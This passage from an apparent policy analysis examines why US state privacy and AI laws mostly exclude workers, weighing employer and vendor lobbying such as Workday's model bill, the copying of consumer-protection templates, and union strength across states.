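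Amazon's draft influenced bills well beyond Virginia. In *Privacy Wars*, Feathers (2021) counted 14 states with privacy bills built on the same framework or weaker ones. According to The Next Web (2022), legislators and earlier press reports indicate that technology companies also provided draft language in Utah, Washington and Minnesota.

### Workday's model bill

Workday, the human resources software company that Derek Mobley is suing over its screening tools, tried to shape AI bills that, unlike the privacy laws, covered hiring. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* drew on a copy of Workday's model bill, which the company had marked confidential but apparently shared widely with legislators. In January and February 2024, legislators in New York, Washington, Rhode Island, Connecticut, Illinois and California introduced bills whose central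 parts closely resembled it.

The most important similarity was the influence threshold. The bills applied only to a tool that a company had "specifically developed and marketed to, or specifically modified to be the controlling factor" in a consequential decision. The test depended on what the vendor built and sold the tool for and whether anyone changed it, not on how recruiters used it.

One of Workday's tools rates the match between a résumé and a job posting as strong, good, fair or low. Suppose a hospital uses a tool like this to screen 1,000 applications for a records clerk. The software rates 120 of them as strong, and a recruiter reads only those and invites ten people to interview. The other 880 lose the job because of a rating, since nobody opens their résumés. But the vendor sold the tool as an aid to recruiters, and the hospital never altered it. Nobody developed, marketed or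 modified it to be the controlling factor, so the hospital would not have to assess its impact or tell applicants about it.

If the hospital turned on a setting that automatically rejected every low match, it would probably have modified the tool to control the decision, and the law would apply. The clause covers automatic rejection but not a recruiter who never reads past the top of the list, although rejected applicants cannot tell the difference. Texas's HB 1709 also set a high threshold, but the hospital would have had a harder time avoiding it because it measured the weight a score carried in the actual decision. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called Workday's wording a "loophole that swallows the entire law".

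Workday's model also let companies check themselves, since it required impact assessments, which the company that builds or uses the tool can carry out, instead of outside audits. Workday called such assessments a "tried and tested tool", and they may well improve a careful company's software. They are weak when combined with the controlling-factor clause, because the employer decides both whether the law applies to its tool and, if so, whether the tool is fair. An outside auditor could at least question the employer's decision that the law doesn't apply.

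The model bill gave workers no right to sue either. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that people expect to be able to sue over discrimination at work. Workers could still bring federal discrimination claims, which a state bill cannot remove, but they could not sue over violations of the bill's new duties, such as a missing notice or assessment. California's version left enforcement of those duties to the attorney general and the state's Civil Rights Department, and critics doubted that such offices have the staff or expertise to police every workplace.

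Workday says that it has been "helping lay the groundwork for AI regulation since 2019". It defends the threshold as a way to separate decisions that AI controls from those in which an informed person uses AI output and remains accountable. This defense has some merit, because a law that covered every tool a recruiter consulted would cover keyword searches and spreadsheets, and most employers would treat the paperwork as a formality. But legislators could have covered only tools whose scores materially influenced the result, which would have kept the hospital's tool inside the law and excluded the spreadsheet.

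Workday also denied lobbying on AI governance in Rhode Island or Illinois. The similar wording in those states doesn't contradict this, because legislators can get a model bill from each other. But Washington State Representative Clyde Shavers said he worked with Workday and other technology companies on his bill. Connecticut State Senator James Maroney, who leads a multistate group of legislators working on AI, said he considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model bill.

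Workday's influence had limits, and none of the six bills became law in 2024. Workday had endorsed the California bill, AB 2930, but Pluribus News' *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill* reports that the company moved to "support if amended" after legislators changed the text. Chandler Morse, Workday's vice president of public policy, called this "disappointing". The episode shows that Workday did not fully control the bill, though it also suggests that the company's support for regulation depended on the terms.

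Workday had a large stake in those terms. In *Workday's Perspective on AI Regulation at the State-Level*, a set of slides for state legislators, Laufer (2024) said that Workday's platform processed nearly one in four US job applications. Laufer also said that developers "don't make consequential decisions" and that the companies using their tools do. Workday makes a similar argument in the Mobley case. A law based on that distinction would help the company in court as well as in the market, which fits Stigler's theory better than simple opposition to regulation does.

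Large employers may not welcome that division of responsibility, because it leaves them with the decisions and much of the liability. Employers and vendors have separate interests, though they sometimes want the same clause. Workday's model bill applied to employment decisions, so it is evidence about the influence threshold, which affects what software a law covers, but not about why privacy laws exclude workers.

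Sponsors later narrowed their bills further. Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed Delegate Michelle Maldonado's AI bill in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *State Efforts to Regulate AI Hiring Pivot After Trump Pushback* (2025) reports that Maldonado and Maroney were both considering bills that would require little more than disclosure. TechNet, a technology trade association, called transparency "a more workable path" than some of the more onerous proposals. Industry resistance was one reason for the change, but the Trump administration was also threatening to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws it disliked.

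### What lobbying registers show

States require lobbyists to register and disclose their clients, and usually also what the clients spend and which bills or subjects they follow. Some states also require clients to disclose their position on each bill. These records are the obvious place to check claims about influence, but they are easy to misread.

Amazon reported spending $163,914 on lobbying in Virginia in 2019–20, according to *Amazon*, a page where the Virginia Public Access Project collects the company's filings. It paid lobbyists $141,125 of this, including $54,000 to Meade Spotts's firm, Spotts Fain Consulting, and $42,000 to Brian Moore, one of Amazon's own managers. It spent another $891 on entertainment. Amazon's three lobbyists listed their subject as "all matters relating to Amazon".

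The page also lists 15 bills, including the state budget and bills on drones, solar panels, worker classification and the management of personal data. It does not give Amazon's position on any of them or show how much time Spotts spent on the personal data bill. The entry covers the year before the 2021 privacy law, so at most it shows that Amazon was already paying the firm that later gave Marsden his text.

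Such an entry would not reveal that a lobbyist wrote a bill. The public knows this happened in Virginia because Marsden answered a reporter's question. Lobbying totals also leave out donations. Amazon gave Virginia politicians $277,500 in 2020, well over its reported lobbying costs for 2019–20.

The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, used state records to add up what technology companies spent on lobbying in Connecticut from January 2019 through March 2021. CPO Magazine, summarizing the site's wider investigation, reports that some of the largest companies spent over $100,000 in each of several states to support such bills. These sums are small for companies of that size, and Olson's theory suggests they would pay them willingly. The Markup also combined the records with interviews to connect lobbyists directly to the terms of bills in Connecticut, Florida, Oklahoma, Washington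 and Texas.

Trade associations make lobbying registers harder to interpret, because a filing by a group such as TechNet does not show which member asked for a particular change. The Next Web counted 445 lobbyists and firms working for large technology companies, and found that TechNet had testified or commented on privacy bills in at least ten states since 2021. When Washington State considered a bill on face scans and voice recordings, Amazon took no public position and let groups it funded oppose the bill at hearings. Reuters used public-records requests to obtain emails showing that legislators had inserted alternative language from lobbyists, often verbatim. Amazon later said in a document that the resulting 2017 law would have "little, if any" direct impact on its practices.

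Lobbying registers can show that a company lobbied and roughly how much it spent, but emails, drafts and interviews are much better evidence of what it changed.

### Employee data in Congress

The clearest evidence that employers asked for the exemption is a letter the HR Policy Association sent to Congress on May 6, 2022, asking it to exclude employment data. Five weeks later, the association told members in *Privacy Legislation Gains Steam in Congress* (2022) that this "top priority" was "largely accomplished" in the draft American Data Privacy and Protection Act.

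The draft exempted job applicants' data, business and emergency contacts, and information needed to run benefits. The association warned that this might not cover every use of data in employment. It was right, because the pick log of Ana, the warehouse worker, fits none of those categories. In July, a House committee approved a version that also exempted information about an employee "acting in a professional capacity for the employer", which would seem to cover the log. HR Policy Association's *House Panel Passes Data Privacy Bill* noted that the association had long advocated such exclusions.

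This sequence is stronger evidence than the letter alone. The association wanted a broader exemption and identified a gap, and the next version of the bill filled it. But other people may have asked for the same change, and committee staff may have noticed the gap themselves.

Employers and vendors did not get everything. The July bill still required large companies to submit yearly assessments of algorithms that screen job applicants, and it left state laws on employee privacy in force. The committee approved it by 53 votes to 2, and the association reported that many privacy advocates had received it well. Both members who voted no were from California, where legislators feared that the bill would weaken their state's privacy rules. Apparently few people in the debate saw leaving out workers as a reason to oppose the bill, as Wilson's account of client politics would predict.

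Congress never passed the 2022 bill. On April 7, 2024, committee leaders released another proposal, the American Privacy Rights Act, which also left out employee information. According to National Law Review, its preemption of state laws was stronger than the 2022 bill's.

The latest attempt is the SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans introduced on April 22, 2026. *The SECURE Data Act*, by the privacy software vendor Captain Compliance, lists employee data among the bill's exemptions. The law firm Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill* (2026) explains that the bill largely follows the framework that most states with privacy laws have adopted, and would replace those laws with a federal one. Unless Congress preserved state protections for employees, as the 2022 bill did, workers in California could lose the only general privacy law that covers them.

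The House group behind the bill received more than 250 written responses, according to National Law Review's *One Nation, One Privacy Law* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Business Associations Welcome Federal Data Privacy Legislation* lists the Business Roundtable and several industry coalitions among the bill's supporters. Crenshaw (2026), in *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act*, opened by praising the bill's uniform national standard and predictable enforcement. These groups had several other reasons to like the bill, and their support for it is weaker evidence that they won the exemption than a request for the exemption would be.

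### Who asked for the exemption in the states?

No comparable sequence is on record for Virginia or the states that followed it, where industry lobbyists visibly fought over other clauses. *The Tech Industry Playbook* (2025), by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), describes how Montana State Senator Daniel Zolnikov compared notes with other states and found that lobbyists were pushing Utah's weaker law as a model in Montana while accepting Connecticut's stronger one in Maryland. Both models exclude workers, so employers would get the exemption whichever one legislators chose, and lobbyists had no need to spend time on it.

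Employers' power could still explain the exemption. Sponsors may have left workers out because they expected a fight with every large employer in the state, in which case employers would not have had to lobby. Olson's and Wilson's theories allow for this kind of influence, but it leaves no evidence to show that sponsors hadn't just failed to think about workers. A draft that covered workers until employers objected would be much stronger evidence of employers' influence, and the federal bill of 2022 is the closest example outside California.

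The HR Policy Association's letter to Congress is also a reason not to give the association too much credit for the exemption. The association was asking federal legislators to do what state legislators had already done. By May 2022, it could tell Congress that all four states it listed as having consumer privacy laws, California, Colorado, Utah and Virginia, had left out employment data.

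## The view that the exemption was copied from consumer-protection law

Legislators can leave workers out of a privacy law without any employer asking them to. If they start from a consumer-protection statute or another state's privacy law, the exclusion is already in the text and stays there unless someone notices and removes it. This would explain why the states have the exemption even though employers, who asked Congress for it, are not known to have asked the states.

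### Why privacy bills start with shoppers

The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal privacy enforcer, polices "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Since the late 1990s it has used that power against companies that broke promises about their customers' data. States have similar statutes, which their attorneys general enforce, and legislators who wanted broader privacy rights built on them. According to Zweifel-Keegan, this history explains why most state privacy laws do not apply to nonprofit organizations and why they generally do not apply to people acting as employees.

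The statute books reflect the same history. The Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-575. Definitions* is in the title "Trade and Commerce", which does not include the state's labor laws.

Legislatures also divide bills among committees by subject, and a privacy bill usually goes to one that handles consumers, commerce or technology. Connecticut's privacy law came from State Senator James Maroney, who, according to IAPP's *What's next for US state-level AI legislation*, co-chairs the General Law Committee, which handles consumer protection. These committees mostly hear from retailers, banks and consumer groups. The labor committee handles wages and working conditions, and hears from unions and employers. A sponsor who added workers to a privacy bill might need approval from both committees, and either could block it.

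But committees cannot be the whole explanation. Colorado has a combined business and labor committee in each chamber, yet its 2021 privacy act excludes workers in more detail than Virginia's does.

### The same words in many statutes

Washington State legislators considered a broad privacy bill, the Washington Privacy Act, in 2019, 2020 and 2021. They never passed it, but its framework spread to other states, most importantly Virginia. The table compares the bill's 2021 text, from the Washington State Legislature, with four statutes and a later Washington bill. The Virginia wording is as quoted in Butler Snow's *Virginia's Privacy Law* (2021), and the Colorado wording as quoted by Argento and colleagues.

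| Law or bill | A consumer is a resident... | A consumer is not... |
|---|---|---|
| Washington bill, 2021 | "acting only in an individual or household context" | "a natural person acting in a commercial or employment context" |
| Virginia, 2021 | "acting only in an individual or household context" | "a natural person acting in a commercial or employment context" |
| Colorado, 2021 | "acting only in an individual or household context" | anyone in an employment context, "a job applicant", or "a beneficiary of someone acting in an employment context" |
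| Texas, 2023 | "acting only in an individual or household context" | someone "acting in a commercial or employment context" |
| Washington bill, 2025 | who "acts only in an individual or household context" | "an individual acting in an employment context" |
| California, 2018 | of any kind | (no exclusion in the definition) |

Drafters in four states are very unlikely to have chosen the phrase "individual or household context" independently. The Record reports that many other states then copied Connecticut's law, partly because Maroney promoted it among legislators elsewhere. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Anatomy of State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2024) found that the nineteen state laws passed by 2024 typically also left out data that businesses collect from each other.

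California did not use this template. It defines a consumer as any resident, so its legislators had to exempt employees in a separate clause, which they gave an expiry date. When the clause expired, workers were covered without a change to the definition. In the other states, the exclusion is part of the definition and lasts until legislators amend it.

Legislators can copy an exclusion knowingly. When a Washington House committee considered the 2021 bill, the Washington State Legislature's analysis for its members listed the definition of "consumer" first among the key terms and included the sentence on employment. The 2025 bill, the Washington State Legislature's *SHB 1671*, removed "commercial" from that sentence but kept "employment", so somebody had evidently reread it and still left workers out. The change might have helped a self-employed plumber who buys supplies for her business,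 but not anyone she employs.

### Virginia's AI bill

Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025), introduced by Delegate Michelle Maldonado in January 2025, covered AI systems that make or significantly influence consequential decisions. It would have been added to the same trade title as the state's privacy law, and it had the same exclusion for people acting in a commercial or employment context. The law firm Ogletree Deakins pointed out that the bill's definition of "consumer" left these people out, even though its list of consequential decisions included "access to employment". Texas's HB 1709 had the same conflict.

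Ogletree Deakins thought the Virginia bill would ostensibly have protected job applicants, but Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation* said it would not apply to Virginians acting in an employment context. As in Texas, applicants would have had a stronger claim to protection than current employees.

This contradiction is some of the best evidence for copying. An employers' lobbyist who wanted jobs left out would have struck "access to employment" from the list to settle the matter. A drafter who took the definition from a privacy law and the list from elsewhere would produce this contradiction. Employers might have welcomed the ambiguity, but that doesn't show that they asked for it.

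Consumer privacy groups also criticized the bill. EPIC's *VA letter on HB 2094* (2025) urged state senators to oppose it unless they amended it, on the grounds that it would leave Virginians without meaningful protection. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill.

### Why legislators copy

Most state legislators work part-time, with few staff and little access to specialists in data law. They also have to work fast. Maldonado introduced HB 2094 on January 7, for example, a House committee had replaced its text by January 27, and on February 16 EPIC warned the Senate that the bill was moving quickly. Copying a definition that other states already use saves legislators time and gives opponents one less thing to attack.

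Legislators also copy on purpose so that companies do not face a different rule in every state. Clyde Shavers, the Washington representative who worked with Workday on an AI bill, told The Record that legislatures should collaborate to avoid "opposing or discrete legal regimes" that companies would struggle to comply with.

Maroney built a group to do this for AI. According to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*, he described his plans in May 2023, and the group grew from more than 60 lawmakers to more than 200, from at least 45 states. Maldonado was a member. Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024) says the group aims to avoid the patchwork of rules that technology companies warned about. The group did not adopt an official bill. Its open letter, published by IAPP as *Why now is the time to act on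 US state AI legislation*, says that members would share resources but that one member's model legislation did not imply the others' endorsement.

Companies and their critics both addressed the group. A Workday executive presented the company's ideas in March 2024, and the software industry's main trade association testified in January 2025 (Abbate, 2025, *Testimony of Bethany Abbate*). EPIC spoke about the Connecticut and Texas AI bills and asked for a private right of action and broad definitions without loopholes. The group's reach made it an efficient place for both sides to persuade legislators.

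The Future of Privacy Forum ran the meetings. Its *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* calls the forum a "neutral facilitator" and says that lawmakers set the agenda. The forum withdrew in February 2025. That April, according to Privacy Daily's *Conn Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI Privacy Bills* (2025), US Senator Ted Cruz was investigating whether the forum had used federal grant money to promote AI laws, and Maroney said the group was "on pause". Maroney insisted that the forum had provided only administrative support. By May, members were preparing a letter against a proposed federal ban on enforcing state AI laws, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025).

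### What else the template leaves out

The sentence that exempts employees also excludes people acting in a "commercial" context. A sales manager whose work email sits in a supplier's marketing database, for example, has no right to see or delete it. Argento and colleagues note that California is almost alone in protecting business contacts. Employers did not need this exclusion to keep their own workers' files private, so it looks more like a drafter's attempt to define a consumer than a rule designed by employers.

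The exemption for nonprofits supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Large nonprofits such as hospitals and universities employ many people and can pay their own lobbyists. Companies that sell lists of business contacts would also have had a reason to want those contacts exempted.

The nonprofit exemption also raises a problem for the copying view. Zweifel-Keegan lists five states that departed from the usual exemption: Colorado and Oregon apply their laws to nonprofits, and New Jersey, Maryland and Minnesota exempt only a few. Legislators in all five states narrowed this inherited exemption but kept the exclusion for workers, and inertia alone doesn't explain the difference. Extending the law to nonprofits is easier, because a charity's donors can use the same rights as a store's customers, whereas rights for workers need adapting. Sponsors may also have expected much more resistance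 from employers.

### Lobbying the template

Copying explains how a clause spreads but not where it came from. A lobbyist gets the most for her effort by changing the text that other states will copy. Suppose it costs a trade association $100,000 to defeat a clause protecting workers in one state. Doing so in 23 states would cost $2.3 million. Getting an exclusion into the first draft might cost $100,000, and legislators elsewhere would then copy it at no further cost to the association. Workers' advocates would have to win an amendment in every state that copied it.

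Technology companies worked on the early drafts. They backed the Washington bill, and an Amazon lobbyist gave Virginia's sponsor the text of his bill. But it is not known who wrote the sentence on employment, or why. A lawyer adapting consumer law could have written it without much thought, or a company's lawyer could have added it to benefit the company. Its later spread would look the same in either case.

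The definitions therefore cannot show how much of the exemption came from consumer law and how much from employers. A new subject, where legislators had no template to copy, is a better test.

### Prices and pay

Companies can use personal data to set an individual price for a shopper, a practice usually called surveillance pricing, or an individual wage for a worker. The two practices rely on similar software and raise similar complaints, but only the first affects people as consumers. If starting from consumer law matters, we would expect legislators to ban surveillance pricing and leave bills on individual wages waiting in a labor committee, even when the sponsors are the same.

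New York comes close to a controlled comparison because the same legislators, State Senator Rachel May and Assemblymember Torres, sponsored bills on both prices and pay. May's price bill went to the Consumer Protection Committee, which she chairs. Her wage bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8872* (2026), and Torres's version, New York State Assembly's *A. 9641* (2026), would have amended the labor law, and both went to labor committees. The wage bill barred employers from setting individual pay using surveillance data, such as a worker's behavior or personal characteristics, unless the data directly related to the worker's tasks or costs of doing the work. As introduced, both the price and wage bills let people sue, for $500 to $5,000 per violation over prices, according to BillTrack50, and for at least $3,000 over pay.

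Only the price bill reached the governor. It passed the Senate 39 to 21 and the Assembly 100 to 42, according to O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31, 2026 to act on it. If Ana, the warehouse worker, lived in New York and Hochul signed the bill, the retailer could not use her browsing history to charge her more for batteries, but the act would not stop it from using the same history to work out how little it could pay her for an extra shift.

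The wage bill also shows a sign of copying. It applies only to wages, but one section requires employers to publish procedures for software that affects decisions on "wages or prices". The mention of prices is probably left over from a bill that covered both, which suggests that legislators copy protections for workers as well as exclusions.

Business opposition does not explain the difference well. Bloomberg Government's *Industry-Wide Surveillance Pricing Ban to Advance in NY Senate* (2026) reports that Target, Marriott and Lyft lobbied on the price bill, along with technology groups and retailers' associations, and that the bill had worried industry. The bill still passed. Labor committees also do not stop every bill on workplace AI. A bill requiring many employers to report each year on how AI affects their hiring left the Senate Labor Committee in the spring, and Bloomberg Law's *New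 York Moves Toward Mandate on Disclosing AI Impact in Hiring* (2026) reports that it passed both houses, though a duty to report is much easier to accept than a ban.

Price laws are also ahead of workplace AI laws in other states. *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) describes new price laws in Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey, all of which rely on existing consumer-protection law or its enforcers. Maryland's covers food, New Jersey's covers groceries, and Connecticut's covers retail more widely. New Jersey's also lets shoppers sue. In November, New Jersey legislators were still considering bills on AI in employment decisions (Brodner, *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions*, 2026). In Illinois, a wage bill went back to the House Rules Committee in March (Illinois General Assembly, *HB4987*, 2026).

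The Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026) protected any "consumer or worker" and made a violation a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer-protection act. Legislators passed it by 41 votes to 23 in the House and 19 to 15 in the Senate, so starting from consumer law does not force legislators to leave workers out. Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill on June 2. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had asked him to in *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis* (2026), objecting to the bill's effect on both pricing and compensation tools. Polis complained that the bill would reach technology that only "incidentally influences a price or wage amount" and would punish lower prices as well as higher ones, according to Route Fifty's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026). His complaint about lower prices would also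 have applied to a bill on prices alone, so the wage provisions were not obviously the reason for the veto.

It is harder to explain by institutions why New York City's ban on surveillance pricing covers only customers, because the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which will enforce it, already handles both customers and workers. Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that the City Council approved the ban by 44 votes to 5 in November. The FTC has taken a broader approach, ordering nine companies in October, including Uber and Walmart, to explain how they use personal data to raise some customers' prices and lower some workers' pay.

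The most obvious rival explanation is that prices affect everyone. The Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026) finds that algorithmic pay is established in app-based work, and the evidence for it in other jobs is thinner. Far more voters buy groceries than drive for Uber, so legislators can expect a bill on prices to be more popular than one on pay without any theory of consumer protection. New York's price bill also had a head start, because the state had passed a law in 2025 requiring companies to disclose algorithmic pricing.

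The price bill also had stronger supporters. Attorney General Letitia James made it a major priority, and her allies included the AFL-CIO, the main US labor federation, and the unions that represent retail and grocery workers. These unions had good reason to care about software that sets pay, but they put their effort into a bill about the prices their members face as shoppers.

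## The view that union strength decides who is covered

Unions represent workers as consumer groups represent shoppers. If legislators give rights only to people whose advocates press for them, we would expect the law to cover workers where unions make workplace software a priority, and to leave them out where unions are weak, take no part in privacy debates, or prefer to protect their members by other means.

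The last condition makes the claim hard to disprove. If a state with strong unions covers workers, a defender of the claim can say the unions won, and if it doesn't, that they wanted something else. The claim is useful only with separate evidence of what the unions asked for, which some unions publish.

### What a union can do about software at work

A union could ask the sponsor of a consumer privacy bill to strike the words that exclude workers. Ana, the warehouse worker, would then have the same rights over her pick log as over the records of her purchases. The bill would already contain deadlines and an enforcer.

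Striking the exclusion would benefit unions less than their total membership suggests, because state privacy laws mostly regulate businesses and about half of all union members work for governments. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026) reports 7.3 million members in the public sector and 7.4 million in the private sector, where only 5.9 percent of workers belong to a union. The change would do nothing for unionized public school teachers, and most of the benefit would go to private-sector workers who pay no dues.

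A union could also sponsor a separate bill on workplace technology or bargain over technology in its contracts. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) reports that its members at POLITICO used AI terms in their contract to win an arbitration case after managers introduced AI tools without following the agreed safeguards. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails*, the Culinary Workers Union won a requirement that casinos warn workers before introducing new technology.

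Union contracts can fit a particular workplace and do not need a governor's signature. But unions represent only 11.2 percent of US wage and salary workers. Mancur Olson's theory of collective action suggests that a self-interested union would still prefer contracts, because a law also protects people who never joined. In practice, unions pursue both contracts and laws. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that an AFL-CIO task force planned to help unions bargain over AI and to write model bills for state leaders.

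### Why a separate bill can look better

Consumer privacy laws rely on each person to use her own rights, which suits shoppers better than employees. Suppose 10 of the 800 pickers in a retailer's warehouse opted out of productivity scoring. The retailer would know their names, and the speed of the other 790 would still set everyone's target. A rule that a manager must check the facts before firing anyone over a low score would protect all 800, and nobody would have to draw attention to herself by asking.

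This argument is strongest against opt-outs. It is weaker against a right of access, because a worker can use that right after losing her job, when she no longer risks being fired for asking. A union that rejects the consumer model entirely also gives up the right of access, unless it includes that right in its own bill.

A separate bill for workers also has to pass on its own, so employers can concentrate their opposition on it, and its sponsor can narrow it to get it through. Merchant (2026) notes in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* that sponsors scaled down some of that state's bills to secure passage. Meanwhile, the sponsor of a privacy bill can tell anyone who asks about workers that another bill will cover them. If that other bill fails, workers get the protections of neither bill.

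### What the Communications Workers of America wants

CWA's members work in telecommunications, media, health care and government. In its *AI Policy Toolkit* (2026), CWA asks legislators for rules on automated employment decisions and electronic monitoring, transparency in any broad technology law, job security in particular sectors, notice and retraining for displaced workers, and protection against bias beyond the workplace. CWA's more detailed *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* provides criteria for judging bills, not the text of a bill. CWA based its principles on a presentation by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, so at least this union is familiar with privacy debates.

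CWA's criteria cover more of the workplace than consumer privacy laws do. CWA wants workers to be able to request human review of any automated decision, including decisions about scheduling and discipline, which are hard to fit under the "employment opportunities" in Texas's privacy law. When monitoring workers, employers could collect only the data they need for a legitimate purpose. They would also have to disclose their systems and test them for bias, even if no worker asked.

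However, the list lacks some of the consumer rights that would help Ana most. She would learn that software was scoring her and could appeal a dismissal, but CWA does not ask for a right for workers to see or correct their data. Without the pick log, she would struggle to prove that her scanner was broken. The document also never mentions job applicants, whom unions rarely represent, although "employment decisions" would normally include hiring.

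CWA sets a low threshold for how much a system must influence a decision to be covered. Its criteria include systems that "primarily make or assist in employment decisions". The words "assist in" should cover software that rates résumés for a recruiter, which Workday's model bill would mostly have left out. CWA warns its activists about "Workday Bills", which it says legislators have introduced in at least 11 states.

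Employers could still use the word "primarily" to argue that a tool is not covered. A retailer could argue that its scanners primarily track stock, or that a general-purpose chatbot is not an employment system even if a manager asks it whom to lay off. Workday's wording had a similar weakness, because it also depended on what a tool was for. A drafter could avoid this by making coverage depend on how the employer used the software in the disputed decision.

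Enforcement is the weakest part of CWA's criteria. Most consumer privacy laws name the state attorney general as enforcer, but the criteria specify no enforcer and include no private right of action, though the union praises Colorado's 2024 AI law partly for its enforcement mechanisms. The criteria would give unions a right to test an employer's systems for discriminatory effects. That would help in a unionized workplace, where the union could also use the grievance procedure in its contract, but other workers would depend on whatever enforcer legislators chose.

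### The bills of 2025 and 2026

Union-backed bills on workplace technology multiplied in 2025. Khan and Bernhardt (2025), in *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies*, report that legislators introduced several hundred bills on technology and work that year. Their guide at the UC Berkeley Labor Center covers more than 350 bills and laws that unions introduced or that directly affect workers. It includes laws from earlier years, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from it.

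The most ambitious bills, in California, Massachusetts and several other states, would have regulated both monitoring and algorithmic management. They covered firms of every size, and independent contractors as well as employees. Many required detailed notice and a human to make the final decision, and some banned predictive profiling of workers or individually set wages. None became law in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's.

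The bills that passed mostly protected particular occupations. Illinois barred AI from replacing mental health workers and community college faculty, and Nevada did the same for mental health counselors in schools. Oregon and California stopped companies from advertising chatbots as licensed nurses or health care professionals. These laws give nurses and professors some security but don't let Ana question her score.

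Unions did better in 2026, especially in California, where Newsom signed several of their bills, including a narrower version of the one he had vetoed. Legislators elsewhere were more interested in tracking job losses than in regulating automated decisions. At least seven states considered bills requiring employers to disclose job losses or hiring disruption linked to AI or automation, according to LexisNexis. Connecticut enacted one in May, and California enacted its own disclosure law in September.

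### Union membership and coverage in eight states

The table compares the Bureau of Labor Statistics' union membership rates for 2025 with legal coverage. The legal entries mostly follow LexisNexis's list of states with laws on AI in employment, and cover only workers in private companies.

| State | Union members (% of wage and salary workers) | Do state privacy or AI laws cover private-sector workers? |
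|---|---|---|
| New York | 21.3 | Little: notice of monitoring |
| Washington | 18.0 | None listed |
| Connecticut | 16.1 | Yes: AI law |
| California | 14.9 | Yes: privacy law and AI rules |
| Illinois | 13.1 | Yes: ban on discriminatory AI |
| Colorado | 5.9 | Yes: AI law |
| Virginia | 5.4 | None listed |
| Texas | 4.9 | Barely: ban on intentional discrimination |

Union strength does not predict coverage in these figures. Union membership averages 12.5 percent in the four states with a "yes" and 12.4 percent in the other four. But the result depends heavily on how one classifies New York. Manatt's *State Law Updates in California, Maine and New York* lists it among the states that require employers to notify employees of surveillance. If that counted as coverage, membership would average 14.3 percent in the states that cover workers and 9.4 percent in the rest, and union strength would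 appear to predict coverage quite well.

This comparison is weak evidence because moving one state reverses the result. The eight states are also not a random sample, since several were included because their laws are well known. The union membership rates are uncertain too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that its state figures are based on few observations, and Colorado's rate fell from 7.7 to 5.9 percent in a single year.

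The 24 state privacy laws are a somewhat better test because they all deal with the same question. Only California's covers workers, yet Connecticut, Rhode Island and Oregon have higher union membership, and New Jersey's is almost the same. Union membership alone cannot explain why California is different.

Timing may explain more than union strength does, since legislators had passed twenty of these laws by the end of 2024, before most of the union-backed bills appeared. The four states that passed privacy laws in 2026 still left workers out. In three of them, Alabama, Louisiana and Oklahoma, fewer than 7 percent of workers belong to unions, which fits the view that union strength decides who is covered. Vermont, at 13.1 percent, fits it less well.

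Colorado shows that workers can win coverage without strong unions. Its legislators put employment in the same AI law as housing and health care, so workers gained from a bill that also protected many other people. In Washington State, unions are strong, but even the privacy bill that legislators considered in 2025 excluded people at work. The Stand's *Labor wins in the 2026 legislative session* (2026) reports that more than two dozen of the labor movement's priority bills passed in that session, including a ban on noncompete agreements.

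### What New York's unions won

New York has the highest union membership in the table and few statewide rules on how private employers use software. Its unions won protection from AI, but mainly for government employees.

The state's LOADinG Act originally required state agencies to have a person meaningfully review certain automated decisions and to assess the impact of the systems that made them. It also protected the jobs of agency staff. The Empire Center, a fiscally conservative think tank, quotes an officer of the Public Employees Federation, a state employees' union, telling legislators, "We need to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI systems."

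In February 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that removed the requirements for human review and impact assessments, according to Byte Back. The amended law still barred AI from affecting employees' rights under existing union contracts, according to the bill's caption in LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S00822* (2025). The amendments therefore removed a safeguard for people whose cases state agencies decide with software, but kept the protections for the agencies' unionized staff. In December 2025, another law extended the job protections to local governments, school districts and public universities. These employers must also disclose software that automates employment decisions, according to *Legislative Victory* (2026) by CSEA, a public employees' union.

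New York's unions have asked for less at private companies. New York State AFL-CIO's *Legislative Alert* (2026) supported the AI reporting bill that both houses later passed, as did CWA and the Teamsters. The bill would require employers with 50 or more workers to send the state yearly figures on jobs lost, hours cut and positions left unfilled because of AI, but Ana would learn nothing from it about her own score. CWA members also lobbied for a bill on AI in the news industry, which passed over opposition from employers' associations.

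Hochul may not decide on such bills until the end of December 2026, according to the law firm Seyfarth (2026). The CHRO Association, an employers' group, notes that she has vetoed other AI bills under pressure from business. So even a large union movement may need the governor's support to get such bills enacted.

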